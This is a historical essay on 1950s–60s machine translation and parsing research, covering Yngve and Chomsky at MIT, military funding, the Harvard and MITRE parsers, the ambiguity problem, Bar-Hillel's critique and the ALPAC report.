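The physicist Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project, wanted an adequate description of the language first. Yngve (1956), in *Mechanical Translation Research at MIT*, explained why with the German word "der", which can mean "the", "of the", "who", "which" and several other things. A simple rule could translate "der" as "of the" whenever it follows a capitalised word with no comma between them. German capitalises its nouns, so the rule works for "das Haus der Frau", "the house of the woman". Yngve put the rule's accuracy at about 95%.

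The rule fails where capital letters are a poor guide to structure. In "weil Hans der Frau hilft", which means "because Hans helps the woman", it would produce "Hans of the woman". Further rules could be added for such cases, but Yngve expected the rules to become so entangled that adding more would stop improving the translations. He described such "ad hoc" rules as resting on statistical features of a sample text. A program that analyzed the structure of the sentence could identify the grammatical role of "der" and use the same analysis to change the word order.

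Yngve could not find a description of German precise enough for a computer. He thought linguists had perhaps not known "how to tell a good grammar from a bad one", and reported that Chomsky was working on this problem.

### Yngve's translating machine

By July 1957 Yngve had a plan for the whole process, which appears in a progress report that lists Chomsky among the project's staff, Yngve, Chomsky and colleagues (1957), in *Mechanical Translation*. It has three steps, and the clause about Hans shows what each would have to do:

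1. Recognition. The program uses a grammar of German to work out the structure of the sentence. It finds that "hilft" is the verb, Hans the subject and "der Frau" the object, and it records facts that the words only imply, such as the present tense.
2. Structural transfer. A table of equivalences between the two languages turns the German structure into an English one. Here the verb has to move from the end of the clause to a place before the object.
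3. Construction. The program uses a grammar of English to turn this structure into words: "because Hans helps the woman".

Both grammars were to take the form Chomsky had proposed in *Three Models* and *Syntactic Structures*, which Yngve cited. Each would have phrase-structure rules, transformations, and rules for word forms and spelling. Like Chomsky, Yngve knew of no straightforward way to get a grammar out of a corpus. He wrote that a grammar is "of the nature of a scientific theory and must be discovered". His group was still putting 100,000 words each of German and English on punched tape, and it had investigated statistical techniques that might help a computer find useful facts in a large corpus. But the statistics would only assist the linguists who wrote the rules.

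The machine was hypothetical. The group had almost finished a preliminary English grammar, was well into a German one, and had begun to program the construction step. It had not started on the transfer step, which depended on both grammars, and had only some ideas for recognition. Construction was the natural step to start with when using a generative grammar, and it let the linguists check their work. Yngve and his students had a computer produce random English sentences from a grammar so that they could look for mistakes. ALPAC knew of no other published tests like this.

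Grammar turned out not to be enough for machine translation. In 1964 Yngve wrote that translation research had "come up against a semantic barrier", and that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

### Chomsky's post at MIT

In *Noam Chomsky* (2009), an interview for MIT's 150th anniversary, Chomsky said he had no prospect of an academic job in 1955 because his kind of linguistics did not exist as a field. The linguist Roman Jakobson sent him to Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Wiesner offered him a place on the translation project. Chomsky recalled replying that the project made no sense, that only "brute force" would solve the problem, and that he wasn't going to work on it. Wiesner liked the answer and hired him, mainly to do as he pleased.

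Contemporary records show that Chomsky did belong to the project. MIT's archive names him as the author of two of the laboratory's progress reports titled "Mechanical Translation", Chomsky (1956) and Chomsky (1958), both from April. He is on the staff lists of July 1957 and July 1958, in Yngve, Applegate and colleagues (1958), in *Mechanical Translation*. An undated list in another report titled "Mechanical Translation", by Yngve, Applegate and colleagues, marks him as absent.

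These records do not contradict the interview. The group's work appeared under the heading "Mechanical Translation" whatever its subject. The July 1958 report, for example, describes a programming language for linguists, which Yngve also recommended for algebra. Yngve needed a theory of grammar and Chomsky was writing one, so Chomsky could do his own research while Yngve counted it as a contribution to translation. The lists do not show what Chomsky thought of the project's aims, and only Yngve signed the 1957 plan.

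Chomsky's later description of his colleagues is harder to accept in full, because some of them did work on translation. In *Chomsky's response to Chris Knight's chapter in the new 'Responsibility of Intellectuals'* (2019), he writes that G. H. Matthews was writing a grammar of Hidatsa, a Native American language, and that Robert Lees was working on Turkish. But in 1956 Yngve reported that Lees and Matthews were studying the German verb phrase and testing rules that a machine might use to recognise it. Matthews also signed the 1958 report on the programming language. The linguists may well have done both kinds of work.

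The military also paid for much of this. Yngve's 1956 article acknowledges support from the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and the NSF, though ALPAC's entry for MIT lists only NSF grants. In the 2009 interview, Chomsky said the three armed services had entirely supported his position in the laboratory.

### The Air Force's English grammars

By the mid-1960s the Air Force was paying for transformational grammars directly. It wanted officers to be able to question its command computers in ordinary English, a different goal from translation. In 1971 an Air Force colonel, Edmund Gaines, said it had sponsored linguistic research to build systems "that could understand English queries directly".

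Transformational grammar suited this aim. By then the theory gave each sentence a deep structure, the tree that transformations apply to, and a surface structure, the tree they produce. An active sentence and its passive could share a deep structure, so a computer that recovered the deep structure could treat different wordings of a request as the same request.

IBM wrote one such grammar under an Air Force contract. *Specification and Utilization of a Transformational Grammar* (Rosenbaum and Blair, 1966) describes its rules for relative clauses, questions, passives and several kinds of embedded clause, and a program that applied them. Like Yngve's construction routine, the program generated sentences from the grammar, so that the linguists could check what their rules produced. The grammar could form passives such as "is teased" but not "is being teased", because the passive rule did not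 account for the extra auxiliary. It also wrongly allowed "John said to behave himself".

The MITRE Corporation, which MIT and the Air Force had set up in 1958 to develop air defence and command systems, wrote another grammar and built a parser for it. As many as ten MIT linguistics students worked on the project, and its papers from 1963 name Chomsky as a consultant. Barbara Partee, one of the students, recalled the official justification: in a nuclear war the generals would be underground with some computers, and it would be easier to teach the computers English than to teach the generals to program.

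The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for *Survey of Automated Language Processing 1966* (Bobrow, Fraser and Quillian, 1967). The survey names the MITRE and IBM grammars as the year's two notable attempts to describe a large part of English, and states that "almost all" current language processing used the framework of Chomsky and his colleagues. But it excluded speech recognition and the statistical processing of text, so it finds only that Chomsky's theory dominated rule-based sentence analysis and doesn't measure how much statistical work was going on. It also notes that most of the year's papers on English syntax came from linguists who had not written them with computers in mind.

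### Knight's argument and the replies

The anthropologist Chris Knight has drawn a stronger conclusion from the military connection. In *When Chomsky Worked on Weapons Systems for the Pentagon* (2018), he argues that the Pentagon sponsored Chomskyan linguistics in the hope of using it, and cites the MITRE papers, Gaines and Partee as evidence. He also argues that the military connection explains the theory itself, because Chomsky's experience at MIT and MITRE left him comfortable only with models so abstract that nobody could use them for anything practical, "let alone for killing people".

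Chomsky replied that he had begun this work in the 1940s as an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania and continued it at Harvard before he had any thought of a post at MIT. In *Chomsky has the last say* (Chomsky, 2017), a letter to the *London Review of Books*, he suggested a test, which was to show how the work had changed in any relevant respect after he arrived. He described his consultancy at MITRE as discussing technical problems in syntax with students who had summer jobs there. Both men rely on the students' recollections. Partee told Knight that she and her colleagues had "total freedom" to choose their topics, and that they had tried to convince themselves that taking Air Force money was consistent with their consciences because it would otherwise go to really military purposes.

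Two linguists who have written on the history of the subject also replied to Knight in openDemocracy. Frederick Newmeyer, in *Chomsky's linguistics and military funding*, agreed with him about the Pentagon's interest but thought he was "completely wrong" about its effect on the theory. Randy Allen Harris, in *The history of a science*, called Knight's claim about that effect unprovable.

The dates support Newmeyer, since Chomsky's abstract approach to grammar was in print by 1957, six years before the first MITRE papers to name him. Chomsky could still have had a political motive for making his later work more abstract, but Knight infers that motive from the theory and from Chomsky's situation, and has no statement or document in which Chomsky expresses it.

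### What the theory and the money did for each other

Chomsky's theory did little to start the funding of machine translation. Funding was already growing before *Syntactic Structures* appeared, and Georgetown, the project that received the most traceable money, did not use Chomsky's grammars. MIT's NSF grants came to less than 5% of ALPAC's total. They rose steeply after the book, from $41,400 in 1957 to $225,000 in 1962, but so did the NSF's grants to Harvard, Berkeley and Pennsylvania, so the increase does not show that the NSF favoured Chomsky's ideas. The theory affected spending more clearly in the 1960s, when the Air Force paid IBM and MITRE specifically for transformational grammars, though by then the goal was to query computers in English.

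Funding for machine translation helped generative grammar, although Chomsky had worked out the theory's central ideas in a long manuscript before he joined MIT. The funding gave him a job when he could see no other, and colleagues who wanted grammars of the kind he proposed. The cost was small, with the NSF having granted MIT's translation project $78,700 by the time *Syntactic Structures* appeared. Lees took his doctorate in the electrical engineering department because MIT had no graduate programme in linguistics until the early 1960s.

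ALPAC thought the benefit went beyond MIT. Computer parsing had exposed ambiguities in ordinary sentences that linguists had not noticed, and the committee believed this had helped many of them abandon older views of syntax. The National Academies Press text of its report calls it unlikely that the revolution in linguistics "would have been extensive or significant" without the attempts at translation and parsing. ALPAC had a reason to stress such benefits, because it was recommending public money for computational linguistics. Its point about ambiguity has independent support, because the parsers of the 1960s found far more readings of ordinary sentences than their designers had expected.

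## How rule-based parsers worked and why ambiguity overwhelmed them

The parsers of the 1960s often found the right structure for an ordinary sentence. They also found wrong ones, sometimes more than a hundred, and could not tell which structure the writer had in mind. Even a grammar of seven rules has this problem:

1. S → NP VP
2. VP → V NP
3. VP → VP PP
4. NP → Det N
5. NP → NP PP
6. NP → Pronoun
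7. PP → P NP

S is a sentence, and NP, VP and PP are noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases. Det is an article, N a noun, V a verb and P a preposition. All seven rules are context-free. A small dictionary lists "I" as a pronoun, "saw" as a verb, "the" and "a" as articles, "man", "park" and "telescope" as nouns, and "in" and "with" as prepositions. English needs both rule 3, which attaches a prepositional phrase to a verb phrase, as in "opened the door with a key", and rule 5, which attaches one to a noun phrase, as in "the man with a beard".

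### Ten words, five structures

To parse "I saw the man in the park with a telescope", a program can work upwards from the words. It joins neighbouring pieces whenever they match the right-hand side of a rule, and stores each new piece in a table under its category and the words it covers. If it needs the same piece again, it looks it up instead of rebuilding it. With the words numbered from 1 ("I") to 10 ("telescope"), these are the entries that matter:

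| Words | Category | How the program builds it | Structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4, the man | NP | the + man | 1 |
| 6–7, the park | NP | the + park | 1 |
| 9–10, a telescope | NP | a + telescope | 1 |
| 2–4, saw the man | VP | saw + [the man] | 1 |
| 5–7, in the park | PP | in + [the park] | 1 |
| 8–10, with a telescope | PP | with + [a telescope] | 1 |
| 3–7, the man in the park | NP | [the man] + [in the park] | 1 |
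| 6–10, the park with a telescope | NP | [the park] + [with a telescope] | 1 |
| 2–7, saw the man in the park | VP | saw + [the man in the park], or [saw the man] + [in the park] | 2 |
| 5–10, in the park with a telescope | PP | in + [the park with a telescope] | 1 |
| 3–10, the man in the park with a telescope | NP | [the man] + [in the park with a telescope], or [the man in the park] + [with a telescope] | 2 |
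| 2–10, everything after "I" | VP | three ways to divide it | 5 |
| 1–10, the whole sentence | S | I + VP | 5 |

The program can divide words 2 to 10 after "saw", after "man" or after "park". If it divides them after "saw", the rest is the object, which has two structures. Dividing after "man" gives one more. Dividing after "park" gives two, because "saw the man in the park" already has two. The five structures have different meanings:

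- I saw a man who was in the park and had a telescope.
- I saw a man who was in the park that has a telescope.
- I saw the man, and this happened in the park that has a telescope.
- I used a telescope to see a man who was in the park.
- I used a telescope to see the man, and this happened in the park.

With one prepositional phrase ("I saw the man in the park") there are two structures. Adding a third, "on the hill", gives fourteen, which the same table yields. Everything after "saw" can be the object, in five ways. Otherwise the verb phrase ends before "in" (1 × 2 ways), before "with" (2 × 1) or before "on" (5 × 1), and 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14. A fourth phrase brings the total to 42. These are Catalan numbers, which also count the ways of bracketing a string of items in pairs. For n prepositional phrases the formula is

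(2n + 2)! / ((n + 1)! × (n + 2)!)

Ten phrases give 58,786 structures.

The table keeps the work manageable. A ten-word sentence contains 45 stretches of two or more words, which can be divided in two at a total of 165 places. For 20 words there are 1,330 places, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight. A sentence with ten prepositional phrases after "I saw the man" has 34 words and 6,545 places to divide them, far fewer than its 58,786 structures. So the program can find all the structures quickly, as long as it doesn't write each one out.

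John Cocke designed a method like this for a parser at RAND. It was fast, but it built all the analyses at once and needed so much storage that the program was apparently limited to sentences of about 30 words (Grishman, 1976, *A Survey of Syntactic Analysis Procedures for Natural Language*).

### The Harvard Predictive Analyzer

Susumu Kuno and Anthony Oettinger at Harvard built the largest of the early parsers. Their program read a sentence from left to right and kept a list of predictions about what had to come next. Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards had devised this technique to translate Russian.

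*Syntactic Structure and Ambiguity of English* (Kuno and Oettinger, 1963) gives the rules that the program needs to parse "The summer came." The program begins with one prediction, a sentence. The first word is an article, and a rule states that an article can begin a sentence if the rest of the subject, a predicate and a full stop follow, so the program replaces its prediction with these three. "Summer" fulfils the first, "came" the second and the full stop the third. No predictions remain when the words run out, so the program accepts the sentence. If several rules fit a word, the program copies its list of predictions for each rule and follows each copy separately, dropping a copy when no rule fits the next word.

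By 1963 the grammar had 133 word classes and about 2,100 rules, a size that Grishman calls "staggering". An earlier version had needed 3,500 rules to do less. The program was meant to analyse sentences from scientific papers, so its designers could assume that its input was grammatical. At first they hoped to leave out number agreement, since no scientist was likely to write "the increases was", but they soon found that they needed it to exclude wrong analyses of correct sentences.

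One of their test sentences begins "The increase in flow stress was attributed to vacancies". Both "flow" and "stress" can be verbs, so the program could try either one as the verb of "the increase", but a singular subject needs "flows" or "stresses". The agreement check ended 14 lines of search in this sentence, and Kuno and Oettinger thought these were probably attempts to read "flow" or "stress" as the main verb.

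Writing agreement into the rules would have greatly enlarged the grammar. The rule VP → V NP alone becomes four, because a singular or plural verb can take a singular or plural object. The Harvard group instead added a rough agreement check to the program. Sheila Greibach, also at Harvard, had shown that the check only abbreviated a longer list of context-free rules. Grishman takes the check as a clear sign that context-free grammar is inadequate for natural language, but given Greibach's result, that is true of its convenience and not of its formal power.

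The program used two other tests to abandon hopeless searches. While parsing the same sentence, it dropped 550 lines of search that needed more words than were left, and 155 that predicted nesting beyond a limit of eight. Chomsky had rejected a fixed limit on nesting as a description of English, but no correct analysis in the group's trials had needed more than six such predictions at once, so the designers could not detect any correct analysis lost to the limit.

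The program was slow at first, typically taking one minute for an 18-word sentence and 12 minutes for a 35-word one, according to a 1962 report that Grishman cites. It processed each copy of the predictions separately, so it analysed the same phrase again every time a different copy reached it. Reprogramming made it about ten times faster by 1963. Kuno then had the program keep track of what it had already tried, a method he describes in *The predictive analyzer and a path elimination technique*. Oettinger (1965), in *Automatic Processing of Natural and Formal Languages*, explains the saving with a sentence whose main clause has m possible structures and whose subordinate clause has n. The sentence has m × n analyses, but a program that analyses each clause once might do work proportional only to m + n.

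Oettinger's test results include these five sentences:

| Words | Analyses | Minutes, 1963 version | Minutes, keeping track of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 94 | 42.4 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 136 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 72 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The new method cut the time for the longest sentence from over 40 minutes to 12 seconds, but the sentence still had 94 analyses. Only a few of Oettinger's 19 test sentences had just one analysis. Length was a poor guide to the number of analyses, as the three 25-word sentences show.

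### "Time flies like an arrow"

Oettinger's best-known example is "Time flies like an arrow". An automatic dictionary has to list "time" as a noun, as a modifier of another noun (as in "time bomb") and as a verb that can give an order. If "time" is a noun, it is the subject of "flies", and the sentence has its usual meaning. If it is a modifier, "time flies" are a kind of insect that is fond of an arrow. If it is a verb, the sentence is an order to measure the speed of flies the way an arrow would, or to measure the speed of flies that resemble an arrow.

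Martin Kay of RAND used the same sentence to show how much a parser has to consider before it applies any rule. In *Experiments with a Powerful Parser*, he allows "time" three categories, "flies" two, "like" three, "an" one and "arrow" two. That makes 36 possible strings of categories, though Kay gives the number as 30.

Checking subject-verb agreement does not rule out either reading, because "time flies" can pair a singular subject with a singular verb, and "time flies like" can pair a plural subject with a plural verb. A rule that always preferred the first reading would go wrong on "Fruit flies like a banana", where the sensible reading is about insects. People choose correctly because they know that fruit flies are real insects and that there is no insect called a time fly.

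Most sentences in scientific papers are not puzzles of this kind, but Kuno and Oettinger found similar trouble in them. The program gave four analyses of a sentence that begins "Economic studies show that it could be a billion-dollar-a-year business" and ends "by the 1970's". In one, "show" means "appear", as in "the tests often show up positive", and "that" means "in order that". In two others, "that" is a thing to which the studies show something, either the 1970s or that it could be a business. The fourth was right except that it attached "by the 1970's" in the wrong place.

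For each of the three wrong analyses, Kuno and Oettinger found a rule change that would remove it, but the changes had drawbacks. For example, the program could read "that" as "in order that" only after a word such as "happy" or "surprised". It would then fail on the rare but correct sentence "It has been kept polished that it may glitter forever". They also considered banning the wording "We tell that when and where it should stop", in which "that" refers to a toy, because scientists were unlikely to write it.

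### Running transformations backwards

Transformational grammar gives many differently worded sentences the same deep structure, which seemed to offer some relief. But it describes how to get from deep structures to sentences, and a parser has to go the other way. Grishman identifies three difficulties. First, the parser needs surface trees to start from, and the rules that generate deep structures do not describe surface trees. Second, it has to guess which transformations produced a given tree, and in what order, and third, it has to undo each of them.

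"The food was eaten by the river" shows how the guesses go wrong. The sentence has the form that the passive transformation produces, so a parser can undo that transformation and get "the river ate the food". The intended meaning is that somebody ate the food beside the river. To reach it, the parser has to restore a "by someone" that another transformation deleted. Such deletions are common in English. "John ate cake and Mary cookies" lacks a second "ate", and "five or more radishes" lacks "than five".

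Kay found that plausible rules can also put a parser into an endless loop. In his example, one rule turns B into D and another turns D into B, each only beside certain other symbols. No derivation repeats itself when the grammar generates sentences, but a parser that runs the same rules backwards on the string A D E gets A B E, then A D E again, and so on. A D E is not a sentence of the language, but a real sentence can contain such a string if its words belong to several categories. Kay's program had no automatic guard against this, so its user had to find the loops and write special rules to block them.

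G. H. Matthews, one of the linguists from Yngve's project, suggested avoiding reversal altogether by generating sentences from the grammar until one matched the input. Nobody implemented this, because it would have been extremely slow. The MITRE group did build a working parser, for a grammar with about 275 base rules (which produce the deep structures) and 54 transformations. Its analysis had four phases after the program had looked up the words:

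1. Surface parsing. The group wrote a separate context-free grammar of about 550 rules, loose enough to include every surface tree that the transformations could produce. It also allowed many trees that they could not. A 12-word sentence got 48 trees.
2. Reversal. The program applied 134 reverse rules to each tree, to undo any transformations that might have produced it.
3. Base check. The program tested whether the 275 base rules could generate the resulting tree, and discarded it if they could not.
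4. Synthesis. The program applied the original transformations to each surviving tree, to see whether they gave back the sentence it had started from. This was necessary because the reverse rules did not include all the conditions on the original ones.

Walker (1966) reports in *Recent Developments in the MITRE Syntactic Analysis Procedure* that the parser took 36 minutes to analyse one 11-word sentence, "The general that Johnson met in Washington had traveled eight-thousand miles". The surface parser, which stored partial results much as the telescope table does, found 144 trees in about ten seconds. The remaining phases had to process the trees one at a time, which works out at about 15 seconds each. For a 17-word sentence, the surface parser found 572 trees in 38 seconds and stored them with about 3,150 nodes instead of 57,200, because they had so many parts in common. But at 15 seconds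 a tree, the other phases would have taken more than two hours.

The group's remedy was a set of rejection rules, which discard a tree as soon as it contains an impossible pattern. Walker demonstrates them on "Can the airplane fly?", which has 12 surface trees because "can" may be a container, "fly" may be an insect, and neither verb form shows its number. One rule removes two trees that begin with two noun phrases in a row. Another removes four that mark tense twice, on "can" and on "fly". A third removes three in which the verb's number does not match "the airplane". Of the three trees left, one treats "fly" as a verb that needs an object and another treats it as the insect. Both fail the base check, which leaves only the correct tree.

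On the sentence about the general, rejection rules removed 108 of the 144 trees before any reversal began and 32 more during it. The base check removed another three, leaving the correct one. The total time fell from 36 minutes to about six and a half. The group also hoped to process many trees at once by applying the reverse rules to the shared storage, but Grishman could not establish whether it succeeded.

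### Petrick's automatic parser

The MITRE programmers had written their loose surface grammar and reverse rules by hand for one grammar. Stanley Petrick, who later worked at IBM, wanted a program that would construct a parser from any transformational grammar of a well-defined class. His *Syntactic Analysis for Transformational Grammars* argues that a parser for a single grammar has little lasting value, because linguists doubted that their own partial grammars would survive.

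His program computed a reverse rule from each transformation. For the passive, the reverse rule matched the pattern that the transformation produces and put the pieces back in their active order. The program also extended the base grammar to cover the new structures that transformations create. To parse a sentence, it tried the reverse rules in the opposite order to the transformations. As in the MITRE parser, a final synthesis phase removed false results.

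This generality made the program's search grow exponentially. A reverse rule could fit a sentence even if the transformation had not applied, so the program had to follow both possibilities. Ten such choices in a row give 2^10, or 1,024, lines of search. MITRE's hand-written reverse rules included tests on the tree that ruled out many of these lines. Petrick's program passed only a string of word categories from one reverse rule to the next, so it had no tree to test, and Grishman thought generating such tests automatically would have been far too complicated.

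The theory also kept changing, which added to the work. By the late 1960s linguists were giving words features, such as "plural" or "not plural", and writing transformations that changed them. Petrick noted that if a transformation sets a feature to "not plural", a parser reversing it has to consider three earlier states: the feature may have been "plural", "not plural" or absent. Each extra feature the transformation sets triples the number of possibilities.

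Petrick later made the system fast enough for questions to a database, with most requests taking less than a minute, but only after he stopped constructing the surface grammar and reverse rules automatically and prepared them by hand. Other researchers stopped trying to reverse transformations and built the deep structure during parsing, as William Woods did with augmented transition networks.

### A limit on any general parser

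Peters and Ritchie proved in 1973 that transformational grammars have the power of a Turing machine. Some transformational grammar therefore generates the text of every computer program that eventually stops, and no other strings. A parser that could always tell whether this grammar generates a given string could also tell whether any program would stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936. So nobody can write a parser that will always finish with the right answer for every transformational grammar.

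The difficulty comes from deletion. If transformations can delete material without limit, a short sentence can come from an arbitrarily large deep structure. Searching every deep structure up to some size without finding a match therefore doesn't rule out a larger one that would succeed. A context-free parser doesn't have this problem, because its table has a fixed size for each sentence.

MITRE's 36 minutes came from processing 144 trees one after another, not from the problem the theorem describes. The theorem does not rule out parsers for restricted kinds of transformational grammar. Petrick had already restricted the grammars his program accepted so that there would always be a definite answer, and Oettinger had warned in 1965 that most important questions about unrestricted transformational grammar would be unsolvable. But linguists had not settled which restrictions human languages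 obey, so anyone who built a parser had to choose the restrictions.

### What faster computers could not fix

Computing time was the easiest obstacle to reduce. By 1965 the Harvard program could analyse long sentences in seconds, and Grishman wrote in 1976 that most systems of the time could accept or reject a sentence in under a minute. He thought researchers should worry less about speed and more about managing complicated grammars.

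Missing rules were a less immediate problem. Kuno and Oettinger reported that they had always been able to extend their grammar to cover sentences that earlier versions had rejected. But more accurate distinctions required many more rules. *Syntactic Analysis of Natural Language* (1967) reports Kuno's estimate that considerably refining the Harvard grammar, which already had several thousand rules, would take about ten times as many.

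Interactions between rules were harder to deal with, because adding a correct rule could make the parser worse. A rule allowing a comma between two nouns joined by "and" would have been easy to write, but the Harvard grammar left it out because it would have given "Time passes, and the world changes" two absurd extra analyses. In one, "time passes, and the world" is the subject of "changes", with "time passes" read as a kind of pass. In the other, the sentence is an order to time some passes and some changes. The grammar also had no rule for "I like wine imported from France, beer from Germany and sake from Japan", because that rule would have added a wrong analysis to a test sentence listing the things that slime formation depends on.

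The designers also could not predict all such effects in advance, because mathematicians had proved that no general procedure can determine whether a context-free grammar gives some sentence more than one structure. The Harvard group had to run sentences through the program and examine the output. At a conference in Munich in 1962, M. E. Sherry, who used the program to measure how closely the words in a document were related, observed that a coarse grammar fails on many sentences, while a fine one gives many analyses, some of them almost identical (*Panel on Semantics and Syntactics*, Oettinger and Sager, 1963).

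Even with a complete and correct grammar, a parser would have had to choose among analyses. The slime sentence lists the "size of particles formed by mechanical means", an amount of metal and the purity of some solutions. In the sensible analysis, slime depends on all three. In another, the particles are formed by the mechanical means, the amount and the purity. Kuno and Oettinger acknowledged that the second is just as grammatical, and that rejecting it took more understanding of meaning than anyone could yet give a program. A rule only permits or forbids a structure, so it cannot make one permitted structure more likely than another. At Munich, Oettinger said that nobody knew how to formalise the choice.

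The first version of the Harvard program had produced only one analysis, which depended on the order in which the program happened to search. In the mid-1960s, General Electric used a better method in a system for questioning an Army database. Each grammar rule came with an instruction for searching the database, and the program abandoned an analysis if the search found no matching relation. This worked because the database defined everything that a question could be about. For ordinary text, a program would have needed a reader's general knowledge of the world, which Bar-Hillel thought nobody could put into a machine.

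Oettinger proposed letting people choose among the analyses. Someone at a screen could strike out the impossible categories of "time" before the program began, or reject an absurd phrase as soon as it appeared, and the program would drop every analysis that contained it. In one experiment, researchers used the extra analyses to look for ambiguities in the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. They ran sentences from it through a version of the Harvard program and found several, which they reported to the authorities. Parsers could not rank analyses of ordinary text without human help until researchers began to estimate the probability of each one from examples.

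## The ALPAC report and the end of American translation funding

Choosing between parses took general knowledge, and Bar-Hillel argued that translating some very simple sentences would too, even for a machine with a perfect grammar and dictionary. He had been in the field from the start, and by his own account he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation in 1952. By the end of 1958 he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, at a cost of about $3 million a year.

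Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American groups that autumn and concluded that many of them had the wrong goal. He made the case to the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) and to a wider audience in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He rejected the goal of fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help. Most groups accepted that they would not reach it soon, but one team at Georgetown claimed to be close, and Yngve's group at MIT was still working towards it.

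### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel put his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." He assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing implement and an enclosure for small children. Every reader picks the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could.

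Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and the story doesn't mention this. Weaver had suggested giving the machine more of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that more context helps only a reader who already has the knowledge to use it. Word associations fail too. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the writing implement in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen".

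Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could supply the missing knowledge. He said this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

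He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, and that some articles might contain none. But as long as they turned up occasionally, a service that promised human quality would need a person to check the output.

Bar-Hillel's argument seemed decisive because the research groups were building better grammars and bigger dictionaries, which could not solve the problem he described. Oettinger (1963) called the critique "too well known to bear repeating" and agreed with its main outlines.

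Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but his premise that people would have to put that knowledge into the machine themselves has since failed. Neural language models pick up a great deal of it from their training text. Text about what people put inside what contains much of the information a table of sizes would, and current models have no trouble choosing the playpen meaning of "pen". Elsewhere in the survey, Bar-Hillel came near the eventual solution when he wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations.

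He wanted research on translation to continue, but with the aim of a partnership in which a machine produced a rough version and a human "post-editor" corrected it. He thought commercial services of this kind were within reach. He warned against settling instead for a smooth translation that was right perhaps 95% of the time, because readers could not spot the errors. When a word was doubtful, the machine should print several possible translations, and never choose one merely because it was the most frequent. He also thought researchers underestimated how much work remained. Four hard words with three possible translations each are enough to give a 20-word sentence about 80 possible versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), yet a program that reaches 80 from tens of thousands seems almost finished.

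### The committee

The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF had set up a joint group to coordinate the translation research they paid for. The group wanted independent advice, so in October 1963 the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to form a committee. The Academy appointed ALPAC in April 1964.

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later attacked speech recognition research as well, chaired the committee. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays of RAND and Oettinger. Hockett resigned before the committee wrote its report. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes Hays and Oettinger as disillusioned with the field by then. Nobody on the committee was still working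 on machine translation, but some of the 17 witnesses were, including Garvin and Lehmann.

ALPAC decided that the government could justify paying for such research if it was good science relevant to an agency's mission, or if it promised to save money or meet a practical need. Since the agencies had mostly paid for machine translation on practical grounds, the committee judged it on its usefulness. It defined machine translation strictly, as going from a foreign text to useful English with no human translation or editing. By that definition nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee saw none "in immediate prospect". Bar-Hillel had called this goal unattainable, but ALPAC said only that it was very unlikely to be reached soon.

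### How good the translations were

Carroll designed an experiment to measure translation quality. He took four passages from a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, with three human and three machine translations of each, and picked 36 sentences at random from each passage. The raters were 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who could read scientific Russian. Each rated one translation of each of the 144 sentences.

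The raters first scored how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 (perfectly clear). Then they read the original, or, if they were students, a careful English translation, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. A faithful translation leaves little to add, so a high second score meant a bad translation.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations got 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. At 5 on the scale, a reader could work out the general idea only "after considerable study". The second set of scores put the translations in the same order, and so did the time raters took over each sentence. Some machine sentences scored better than some human ones, but on average every human translation scored clearly higher than every machine translation. These results were the committee's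 best evidence, and other researchers used Carroll's method for years afterwards.

The report also prints four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. The article lists plants that had flown in space, including "luk", which can mean an onion or an archer's bow in Russian. Two systems printed "onion/bow" and two left the Russian word as it was. The other words in the list were wheat, peas and carrots, so this was much easier than the box in the pen, and a program that made sensible use of the neighbouring words could have chosen "onion". The same samples translate guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

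### Cost and speed

The main translation system in regular use belonged to the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio. It turned out about 100,000 words a day and needed a staff of 43, including the post-editors. ALPAC compared it with the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent documents to part-time translators who were often specialists in the subject. The committee imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year, and estimated the cost of each way of serving them:

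| Method | ALPAC's rating of quality | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation, unedited | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Machine translation, post-edited | Fair | $400,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
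| Analysts who can read Russian | (no translation) | $0 |

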